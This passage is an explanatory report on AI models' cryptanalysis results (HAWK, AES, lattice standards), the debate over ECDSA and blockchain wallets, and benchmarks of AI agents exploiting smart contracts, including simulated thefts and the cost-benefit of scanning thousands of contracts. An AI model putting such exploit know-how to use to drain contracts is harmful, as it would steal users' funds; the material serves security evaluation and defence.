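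The refutation removed a reason to believe that certain other problems are hard. For example, theorists had used the hypothesis to show that no method of finding k people who all know each other in a large network is fundamentally better than trying every group of k. That argument no longer works, though Fortnow points out that its conclusion may still be true.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by an expert panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, mentions recent attacks on certain lattices that use OpenAI's refutation. The panel describes them as "slightly subexponential", which again describes how the attacks' running time grows, not how long they take at any particular key size. The attacks do show that a result with no practical use of its own can be used in cryptographic research within weeks.

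### HAWK

An AI model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, while it was still only a candidate in a competition for new signature schemes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world's software follows, held the competition. An international team that included the cryptographer Leo Ducas designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers and entered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls the scheme experimental. By July 2026, HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third.

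On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much faster attack on HAWK. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with help from one researcher in about 60 hours of work, which cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the mathematical objects behind HAWK. Most of the human input was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas.

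The attack roughly halves the scheme's strength in bits. A strength of b bits means that recovering the private key takes about 2^b steps, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the attacker's work by 2^64. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If each step took equally long, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years for 2^64 steps.

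That time applies only to HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers provided as a challenge for attackers. The new attack is also faster than earlier ones against the larger keys they proposed for real use, but it is still impractical there. It takes exponential time, so the designers could have restored the old strength by doubling the key size. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and larger keys would have removed most of that. HAWK was withdrawn the next day.

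The attack therefore ended HAWK's candidacy without threatening any users. Ending it was sensible because a standard may have to protect data and money for decades, and a scheme that has just lost half its strength might lose more. Attacks on other candidates have been more severe. For example, researchers completely broke SIKE in an hour on a laptop while NIST was still evaluating it.

HAWK also shows the difference between a theorem and a procedure. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the scheme's lattice could attack it. Nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently, so the theorem had no practical effect until Claude found one.

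Green was most concerned that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. The tools were well known, and Claude had applied them more thoroughly than people had. If that was enough to weaken a scheme after two years of review, similar attacks may well exist on schemes that have had less. Green thinks this is a greater danger for public-key cryptography, which includes signatures, than for ciphers with a shared secret key. Public-key schemes need a problem with a convenient mathematical structure, and people have found only a handful. Ciphers are deliberately messy, which gives an attacker less structure to exploit.

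The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body that tracks harm from AI, classified the discovery as a hazard rather than an incident in *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), because no blockchain or wallet had been broken. But it also took the discovery as a sign of "a credible risk" that quantum computers and AI together could break Bitcoin's cryptography. The HAWK attack is poor evidence for this, because Bitcoin doesn't use HAWK and, according to Anthropic, the attack doesn't carry over to the other signature schemes in the competition, let alone to elliptic curves.

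Anthropic published a second attack on the same day, against a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher with a shared secret key. The attack works on seven of the ten rounds that this version of AES uses to scramble data. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack on seven rounds, but Cryptography Engineering puts the work still required at 2^89 operations. The attacker must also get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years, so no real system exposes its key in this way.

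Claude discovered the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct, because nobody can run the attack to test it. They could test the HAWK-256 attack by running the program and watching it recover a key.

Anthropic reported that Claude had improved attacks on the Poseidon hash function by less than a factor of ten, one of the smaller findings in its report. Several blockchain projects use Poseidon in systems that prove a computation was correct without revealing its data. A tenfold improvement would reduce security by about 3.3 bits, which would hardly matter to a function with 128 bits of strength. Anthropic did not publish the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the improvement applied to the full function or to a weakened version, as with AES.

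### The November lattice results

On November 30 Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, this time about schemes in everyday use. NIST has standardised ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). ML-DSA is less common so far.

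Both standards rely on hard problems about module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes the computations faster. Cryptographers already knew that this structure might also help an attacker, but the most practical attacks did not use it. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that uses the structure to solve some of these problems in quasipolynomial time. Its running time is n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed.

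CIRG, several of whose members had received the results two weeks earlier, compared the algorithm with the standards as used in practice. It found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Using the new attack to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

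This is partly because the new algorithm gains its advantage as n increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use n = 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. Each added block increases the computation the new attack requires.

The rest lies in the constant that the O conceals. Write the running time as n^(c × log2 n), which is the same as 2^(c × (log2 n)²). For n = 256, log2 n is 8 and the cost is 2^(64c). If c were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps, and the standards would be in serious trouble once large quantum computers existed. A cost above 2^1000 means that c is more than about 15. (This simplification leaves out some smaller factors and treats the effect of the extra blocks as part of c.)

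The same arithmetic shows why cryptographers take the result more seriously than the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis. If researchers could reduce c to 2, the attack would take about 2^128 operations, close to the security level designers usually aim for. Nobody knows whether they can, but finding better constants is ordinary work in this field. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

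Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the research weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards "only slightly". This overstates the practical effect, because the new attack is slower than the old ones at the sizes in use and so has not weakened the standards at all. It also understates the theoretical result, since a drop from exponential to quasipolynomial time is a very large change.

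Some findings were good news for defenders. Anthropic reported no improved attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no improved quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. Other results in the collection strengthened the theoretical case for those unstructured lattices. CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" that they are secure, though schemes built on them are less efficient.

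Unsuccessful attacks are good evidence of security only if outsiders know how hard the attackers tried. The panel therefore urged AI companies to publish which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent on each system.

Ryan recommended that people who already use the standards do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change of keys or algorithms is a greater risk than the attack. CIRG advised them to keep moving to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Older systems are more exposed, since a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. The panel also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations so that one discovery doesn't break them all.

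Its other advice was to design systems in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. That is harder on a blockchain than on a website. A company can update its servers, but a contract whose code can't change will keep accepting signatures from a broken scheme.

On December 3, NIST (2026) said that it had examined Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It also told organisations to speed up their planned move to those standards "aggressively", starting with the systems most at risk. Ryan had expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the results meant for the standards, but NIST's statement came after three days. The statement is therefore better evidence about the attack in its present form than about what the attack may become.

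The lattice papers are separate from the unpublished weaknesses in cryptography already in use. On December 2, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that those weaknesses had been disclosed to the US government.

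## The signatures that protect blockchain wallets

The October dispute was about the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which dates from the 1990s. Most Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use it to sign transactions.

### How a wallet signs

The private key is a whole number, d, that the wallet picks at random from about 2^256 possibilities. The public key is a point on an elliptic curve. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the curve secp256k1, which has the equation y² = x³ + 7, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large prime. A rule for adding points combines any two points on the curve into another point on it. The wallet computes the public key, written dG, by adding up d copies of a fixed starting point, G.

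A tiny version of the curve, using remainders after division by 17, has 17 points and a zero. If G is (15, 13), then 2G is (2, 10), 3G is (8, 3), 4G is (12, 1) and 5G is (6, 6). The coordinates follow no visible order, so the public key (6, 6) doesn't look as if it came from 5. Anyone can still find the 5 by listing the multiples of G until (6, 6) appears, but on the real curve that list has about 10^77 entries.

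The wallet doesn't have to list every multiple of G, because it can use doubling. To compute 100G, it doubles G six times to get 2G, 4G, 8G, 16G, 32G and 64G. It then adds 64G, 32G and 4G. This takes eight operations, compared with 99 for adding G one at a time. A 256-bit private key d needs at most about 500 operations, which take a small fraction of a second. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for recovering d from dG.

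To sign a transaction, the wallet hashes it to a number z and picks a new secret number k. It computes the point kG and calls its x-coordinate r. It then computes s = (z + rd)/k, using remainders again. The signature is the pair (r, s). Rearranging the equation gives k = z/s + (r/s)d, so kG equals (z/s)G + (r/s)Q, where Q is the public key dG. A validator can compute this sum without knowing d or k, and accepts the signature if the resulting point's x-coordinate is r. Altering the payment changes z, so the check fails.

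The wallet must keep the number k secret and never use it twice. In 2013, a faulty random number generator on Android phones made some Bitcoin wallets repeat k, and thieves emptied them. The thieves needed no new mathematics, since bad software can make a sound scheme fail.

### How hard it is to reverse

The best general method published for ordinary computers combines points in many ways until two results match. The number of steps it takes is about the square root of the number of points, or about 2^128 for a 256-bit curve. A machine that performed a billion trillion steps per second would need about 11 billion years. Faster methods exist for certain special curves, which designers avoid. secp256k1 has a symmetry that speeds up ordinary calculations, but the known ways of exploiting it speed up an attack by less than a factor of two.

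The 2^128 figure describes the best known attack and isn't a proven minimum. A proof that no fast attack exists for elliptic curves in general would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Mathematicians first proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, but the security of ECDSA still rests on the unproven assumption that no fast attack exists.

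### Addresses that have never signed

Many Bitcoin addresses are hashes of public keys, so a thief who sees only the address doesn't have the public key, which is the point on the curve needed to calculate the private key. Finding a key that matches a given 160-bit address by trial and error would take about 2^160 attempts. This protection ends with the first payment from the address, which reveals the public key so that other computers can check the signature. Any money still at the address is then protected only by the difficulty of calculating the private key from the public key.

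Some bitcoins lack this extra protection. Some of the oldest, including thousands linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, are held in records that show the public key. Payments to Taproot addresses, a newer type that uses a related signature scheme on the same curve, also show the key. An Ethereum address is part of a hash of the public key, but the account's first outgoing payment exposes the key, and people tend to keep one account for years.

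Hiding a public key protects a wallet better against slow attacks than fast ones, because the key becomes visible while a payment waits to enter a block. A thief who needed a week to recover the private key would be too late, provided the owner had sent the rest of the money to a new address in the same transaction. A thief who needed only a minute might have time to sign a competing payment.

Some public keys can't be hidden. Ethereum's validators sign their votes with another elliptic-curve scheme, called BLS, and must know each other's public keys to count the votes. The people who can upgrade a smart contract or trigger its emergency stop usually do so from accounts that have signed before, which has already revealed their public keys. A thief who recovered the private key to one of these accounts could take over the contract even if its code had no mistakes.

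### "Bunker mode"

On October 7, the day after OpenAI's release, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on Ethereum, called on the industry to "calmly begin planning for 'bunker mode'". *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Drake thought it reasonable to brace for ECDSA to be broken before quantum computers could break it, "in the worst case in months not years". Drake defined a break as recovering a private key quickly, such as within a week, using existing hardware like a large cluster of graphics processors.

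Drake later put numbers on this, which EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* reported on December 2. Current curves have a strength of about 128 bits, and at about 60 bits a large cluster could carry out an attack. If that cluster takes a week for 2^60 steps, its times for the other strengths follow:

| Strength in bits | Who could attack, in Drake's estimate | Time for the same cluster |
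|---|---|---|
| 128 | Nobody | 6 billion billion years |
| 100 | Nobody, including states | 21 billion years |
| 80 | Possibly a state | 20,000 years |
| 60 | The owner of a large cluster | 1 week |

A state with 20,000 such clusters could do the 80-bit computation in a year. To meet Drake's definition of a break, the best known attack would have to become about 2^68 times faster. A drop like HAWK's would come close, since halving 128 bits would leave 64, which would take Drake's cluster 16 weeks. But experts had studied HAWK for far less time than elliptic curves.

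Drake thought OpenAI's results showed that "mathematical superintelligence" had arrived and that mathematicians might make centuries of progress in weeks. FintecDaily's *OpenAI数学突破震惊币圈* (2026) reports that Drake wondered whether ECDSA's 64-byte signatures were too good to be true. Drake also found it suspicious that the release contained so little cryptography. Having seen the US government censor academic work on quantum attacks, Drake assumed by default that officials had intervened behind the scenes.

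The advice was for large holders, such as the exchange Binance and the currency issuer Tether, to move most of their funds to addresses that had never produced a signature. Whenever they made a payment, they were to send the remainder to another new address. Drake repeatedly warned against rushing, since a botched transfer could do more harm than the attack it was meant to avoid. Juan Galt, a reporter at Bitcoin Magazine, joked that only an Ethereum developer would call this "bunker mode", because Bitcoin users are supposed to avoid reusing addresses anyway.

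### The replies

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, called the warning fear mongering. He saw "no evidence whatsoever" of a break in old hardness assumptions such as the one behind elliptic curves. A model's ability to prove theorems doesn't show that a problem believed to be hard is easy. Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin custody firm AnchorWatch, made a similar objection and asked which part of the mathematics behind ECDSA was weakening, since Drake hadn't named one.

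This objection is strong against any claim that a break is likely, but weaker against Drake's claim that a break is possible enough to prepare for. Decades of failed searches for a shortcut are less reassuring once a much better searcher exists, even if it hasn't found anything yet. How much less depends on whether a shortcut exists, which neither side knew.

Lindell and Drake also disagreed about what to trust instead. Drake considered elliptic curves more vulnerable than hash functions because AI could exploit the curves' algebraic structure. Lindell replied that hash functions have the worse record. Researchers have found collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same hash, for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. But a thief attacking a hidden public key needs an input that produces one particular hash, which is much harder than finding a collision. Nobody has published a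 practical way to do that even for MD5, so the historical record does little to weaken Drake's advice about addresses.

Lindell also argued that a general break of public-key cryptography would reach far beyond Bitcoin, since criminals could impersonate banks' websites or sign malware as if it were a genuine update. That's true, but if an attack occupied a large cluster for a week, a wallet holding hundreds of millions of dollars would be a better target than most. The theft would immediately cover the cost of the attack, and no bank could reverse it.

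The Information reported alarm among cryptographers who were more worried than Lindell, and Roberts quoted a Johns Hopkins University expert who said "We might lose public key cryptography". These fears were about where AI was heading, not about a known weakness in ECDSA.

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, took a position between Drake's and Lindell's. He advised against hurrying to move funds but wanted developers to rely less on any mathematics that AI might weaken. FintecDaily reports that he worried particularly about lattices and preferred schemes based only on hashes where possible. Most people had assumed that lattices would be the safe replacement for elliptic curves. Anthropic's lattice results, less than two months later, made Buterin's preference look sensible.

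### What it costs to move early or late

In "Against Cryptographic Doomerism," Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly put a 95% chance on everything being fine, but he still wanted blockchains to prepare. A 5% chance of trouble is high for a system that stores people's savings. His estimate is a personal judgment, and it doesn't measure how bad the trouble would be.

An owner deciding whether to move funds now has to weigh the risk of losing them in a hurried transfer against the risk of theft before a safer opportunity. If one in every 1,000 hurried transfers goes to a wrong address or a scammer and the money is lost, moving now makes sense only if the chance of theft is above 0.1%. An exchange can rehearse a transfer and have several people check it, so its risk of error is lower. But it's also a more attractive target, because a thief whose one cluster needs a week per key could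 attack only about 52 keys a year and would start with the ones that control the most money.

This supports Drake's view that large holders should go first, and Buterin's that ordinary users needn't hurry. EconoTimes gives Drake's threshold as about $10 million or 50 bitcoins. Those amounts don't match, since 50 bitcoins were worth about $3 million that week, but most people hold less than either.

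Those who move early may also have to move again. A new ECDSA address hides the public key only until the next payment from it, so a lasting solution needs a different signature scheme. The replacements produce much larger signatures. An ECDSA signature takes up 64 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of the lattice standard ML-DSA and 7,856 for a compact version of NIST's hash-based standard. Every computer on the network has to process these signatures, so a simple swap would leave room for far fewer payments. Anyone who had switched to lattice signatures in October would also have had reason to reconsider in November.

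Waiting also has risks. Bitcoin can record roughly half a million payments a day. If 50 million addresses each needed one transfer, moving the coins would take 100 days, even if Bitcoin recorded no other payments. The owners might not get that much warning. Roberts points out that a thief with a working method would do better with small thefts that looked like ordinary ones, because an obvious mass theft would destroy the value of the stolen coins.

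Owners who have died or lost their keys can't move their coins. If the public keys for those coins are visible, the community would have to choose between freezing the coins and leaving them to whoever breaks the keys first. Freezing them would violate the principle that only the key's owner controls the money. The Ethereum community's dispute over the DAO shows how divisive such a decision can be.

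Qureshi proposed improving governance so that blockchains can act faster, even if that makes them less decentralised for now. Qureshi also proposed that protocols require a backup signature system. Roberts says this would leave "a clunky copy of everyone's transactions" from which a chain could recover, but isn't sure it would work.

A backup is generally useful only if it relies on different mathematics from ECDSA. Owners could register a second, hash-based key, and the network could switch to it in an emergency. They would have to register it before ECDSA is broken, because afterward the network couldn't tell an owner's ECDSA signature from a thief's. Owners who never registered a second key may have a partial alternative. Many wallets derive their private keys by hashing a list of words that users write down as a recovery phrase. Buterin suggested in 2024 that owners could prove they know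 the words without revealing them. A thief who had worked out the private key by breaking ECDSA still wouldn't know them. This couldn't help owners whose wallets generated keys in another way, and the community would still have to agree to the change.

### The December disclosures

The October argument was about a hypothetical discovery. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the three bodies judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a separate release in which the NSA described a "significant threat" and told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

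Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They don't necessarily conflict. The NSA's stronger wording also covered quantum computing and adversaries who store encrypted messages now to read them later. Those could seriously threaten state secrets even if no one can empty a wallet today. British officials likewise confirmed an undisclosed discovery about cryptography in use and said there was "no immediate threat", according to a Register report that Tsai quotes.

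In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, a software update can't simply correct them. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

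News reports differ on how far the government has restricted the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this by December 4. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. But Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had already shut the research down (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The agency had also proposed security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at new findings.

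According to VandeHei's article, which interstice (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong, the private talks date back to the summer, and the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This fits the official statements only if a "weakness" can fall short of a usable attack, which is how cryptographers normally use the word. They may call a scheme broken once someone finds an attack faster than the scheme was designed to allow, even if that attack is impractical to run.

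A pause would limit what these companies learn, but others could still find the weaknesses. Drake estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about nine months behind the unreleased ones. If that's right, and a model of similar ability is enough, others could make the same discoveries by around September 2027. It could happen sooner, because the companies may have made them some time before December.

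### Whether blockchain signatures are affected

No government or AI company has publicly said whether ECDSA on secp256k1 is affected. The US agencies didn't name any algorithm or currency. The Rupture Brief notes that the December 5 statement leaves open whether Bitcoin's elliptic-curve mathematics is affected. NIST is reassessing its older standards and plans to retire them sooner, according to Soghoian, but its statement doesn't identify which of them, if any, the private findings concern.

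Coinbase wrote that the research in Anthropic's lattice papers "does not affect the signatures Bitcoin or Ethereum use today", as quoted in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026). Coinbase published this reassurance before the NSA's warning, so it can't be taken as a statement about the unpublished findings.

Outsiders have tried to work out the answer from the NSA's guidance. In it, the NSA tells operators of national security systems to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, and for the type of scheme to which BLS belongs. This includes secp256k1 and most of the curves that protect web traffic. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic software of the programming language Go, inferred that 256-bit curves are probably much weaker than people thought. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the NSA hasn't confirmed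 this and doesn't describe any algorithm as broken in the guidance. The guidance is weak evidence by itself, because the NSA had already dropped 256-bit curves from its approved algorithms for such systems in 2015.

Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older public-key system, is affected. His advice is meant for planning and doesn't identify what the companies found. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that a curve named P-256 was broken. Even if the source was right, wallets use a different curve of the same size, and only the unpublished details could show whether the two share a weakness.

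In the October dispute, Drake suspected that companies or officials were holding back cryptographic results. The disclosures show that they were doing so by December, but it isn't known whether they had any such results on October 7. Lindell was right that no public evidence pointed to a break of elliptic curves, and no official evidence does now. But the lack of public evidence is now much less reassuring, because companies that find such a weakness may keep it secret for months.

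### The market and the networks

Cryptocurrency prices barely reacted in October, which Roberts took as a sign that the industry had some time to prepare. But in December, bitcoin fell from a close near $59,600 on the 1st to as low as $50,800 on the 3rd and below $41,000 early on the 5th. That last price was about half its November 4 level, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). More than half of the fall since November 4 therefore came before the NSA's warning. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) reports two other explanations for the December 3 drop: movements of very old bitcoins and talk of higher US interest rates.

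Traders' calm in October and panic in December are little evidence about the security of ECDSA, since almost none of them could have known what the companies had found. After the December 5 statement, Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes and lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon, which shows how little information they had.

The bank Standard Chartered halved its bitcoin forecast for 2027 to $100,000 because decentralised governance could slow the change to new signatures. The blockchains Solana and Zcash are speeding up upgrades meant to resist quantum computers, according to Stone (2026), in *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning*. Ethereum's developers have a proposal to replace ECDSA, BLS and a third elliptic-curve tool with methods based on hashes. The proposal would use compact proofs that many signatures are valid, which would ease the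 problem of signature size. The upgrade has no firm date, and Drake wants developers to formally verify each implementation from end to end, because a mistake in the new code could expose the money that the upgrade is meant to protect.

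## How well AI finds flaws in smart contract code

Researchers have directly measured how well AI can find flaws in code, the ability behind Drake's worry about mistakes in new signature code. In their tests, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and try again when something fails) looks for flaws in contracts that people wrote for real use.

### EVMbench

OpenAI, Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench on February 18, 2026. (EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs Ethereum's contracts.) At release, it contained 120 serious flaws from 40 audits. Most came from Code4rena, a site where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code before a deadline. A few came from the security review of Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments.

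There are three tasks:

- Detect: the agent reads the code from one audit and writes a report. Another AI model compares the report with the human auditors' list and gives a point for each listed flaw that the agent found.
- Patch: the agent edits the code to remove the flaws. A fix counts if the project's own tests still pass and a prepared attack no longer works.
- Exploit: the agent tries to take the funds from contracts on a private, simulated blockchain. A program then replays its transactions and checks the balances.

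When EVMbench launched, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on exploiting flaws and 41.5% on patching them, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*. GPT-5, which was about six months older, scored 31.9% on exploiting. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Models had improved quickly since the project began, when, as Yukseloglu (2026) wrote on behalf of Paradigm in *EVMbench*, the top ones could exploit less than 20% of the critical Code4rena flaws.

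*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the detect and exploit tasks a few weeks later with more models and settings. Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company. The table gives each model's best result in the rerun.

| Model | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.8% | 36.1% |
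| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 29.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% |

These scores are rough because the exploit task covers only 24 flaws, so each one is worth about four percentage points, and Peng and colleagues ran most settings only once. GPT-5.3-Codex got no higher than 49.7% in their rerun, far below the 72.2% OpenAI had reported. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on exploiting at its lowest reasoning effort, 16.7% at the next level and 29.2% at the highest, and these differences look like chance. Changing the software a model uses to run commands also shifted detection scores by up to five points.

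### Why draining a contract is easier than finding every flaw

OpenAI attributes the high exploit scores to the task's clear goal, which lets the agent keep trying until the funds are gone. After each attempt, the agent can see whether its balance has risen. An agent that writes an audit report gets no sign that it has missed something, and some agents stopped after finding a single flaw.

Detection also demands more because an auditor needs to find every flaw, while a thief may need only one. EVMbench has three flaws per audit on average. If an agent has a 50% chance of finding each of three flaws, independently of the others, it will find at least one in 87.5% of audits but all three in only 12.5%. In the rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer than half of the flaws, but it found at least one in 30 of the 40 audits.

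Part of the gap may come from the choice of flaws, because the exploit task uses a much smaller set than the detect task. The Decoder reports that telling agents where to look raised exploit success from 63% to 96% and successful fixes from 39% to 94%. EVMbench's developers concluded that finding flaws was the main difficulty, and that agents could usually exploit or fix them once found.

The detection scores leave out false alarms. If an agent reports something that isn't on the auditors' list, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether it is a mistake or a real flaw that the auditors missed. An agent that reports 20 problems, of which 3 are real, therefore scores the same as one that reports only those 3, even though a developer would much prefer the second report. The exploit task doesn't have this problem, because an attack that doesn't work takes no money.

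### OpenZeppelin's objections

On March 2, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts and maintains a widely used library of contract code, published a critical review of EVMbench. OpenZeppelin's researchers looked mainly at the newest audits, which the models were least likely to have seen in training. They concluded that at least four flaws listed as severe cannot be exploited.

All four are in the Tempo code. One supposed attack needs a number to wrap around when it falls below zero, but the contract uses a version of Solidity that stops the transaction instead. The same safeguard prevents a second attack. A third relies on reusing a signature on another blockchain, but the signature is valid only for the blockchain it names. In the fourth, a user supposedly cancels one order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails a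 check.

OpenZeppelin had a commercial interest here, since it sells audits and was preparing its own AI tools. But its reasons are specific, and any competent developer can check them against the code.

Removing the four disputed entries would hardly change the best detection score. Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 of 120 flaws in the rerun, or 47.5%. Without those entries, its score would be between 45.7% (53 of 116), if it had received credit for all four, and 49.1% (57 of 116), if it had received credit for none. The order in the middle of the ranking could change more easily, because eight of the 26 settings in the rerun found between 32 and 35 flaws. OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the collection, so there may be more invalid entries.

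No public reply from OpenAI or Paradigm is known. OpenAI's announcement now gives the number of flaws as 117 instead of 120, without an explanation. Removing the four disputed entries would have left 116, so the new total doesn't show that OpenAI accepted the criticism. The announcement now gives exploit scores of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5.

OpenZeppelin's other objection was that the models might remember the answers. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, and their reports are public. The agents had no internet access during the test, but they could still have recalled a report. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 sets of code were public before August 2025.

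To get around this, they collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the models to have trained on them. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded cases (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 13 of 22. Memory therefore can't explain all of the models' success. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those on EVMbench, though, because each of these cases had one flaw, which a thief had already shown to be serious. All or nearly all of the agents found six of the 22 flaws, and every agent missed the same four.

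Five agents each had up to six hours per contract to exploit the same contracts, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of the time reading code and never settled on a workable plan. This contradicts the idea that finding the flaw is the main difficulty, but other researchers have had very different results.

### Anthropic's simulated thefts

In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues published a study that measured success by the amount of money taken. They recreated 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, each on a simulated blockchain. An agent had an hour to find a flaw and take the funds. Each model got eight tries per contract and needed only one to succeed. Together, the ten models exploited 207 of the contracts, or 51%, and took a simulated $550.1 million.

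The study's better-known figure of $4.6 million comes from 34 contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them. A year earlier, AI agents had exploited only 2% of the contracts in this part of the test, worth about $5,000.

Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million, or about $4.2 million. The other 17 brought in about $370,000, an average of roughly $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from 13 contracts, but $3.5 million of that came from a single flaw. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw but took only $1.12 million, because it attacked fewer of the places where the flaw appeared. The total therefore depends heavily on how much money a few faulty contracts happened to hold. The researchers found almost no link between the complexity of a contract's code and the size of the loss.

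Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 is too broad. They left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, and their cases came from a public collection of attacks that somebody had already reproduced. The agents also started each simulation with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which few real thieves have, although some contracts lend very large sums for the length of one transaction.

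### The cost of scanning 2,849 contracts

Contracts that have already been robbed are known to have flaws, but a thief looking for new targets must also pay to search contracts that turn out to be sound, or at least too hard to exploit. To estimate this cost, on October 3, 2025, the same team ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain over six months, keeping only tokens with published source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

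Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. For GPT-5, the cheaper of the two, the sums were as follows:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per contract | $3,476 ÷ 2,849 | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found | $3,476 ÷ 2 | $1,738 |
| Proceeds per flaw | $3,694 ÷ 2 | $1,847 |
| Net return | $3,694 − $3,476 | $218 |

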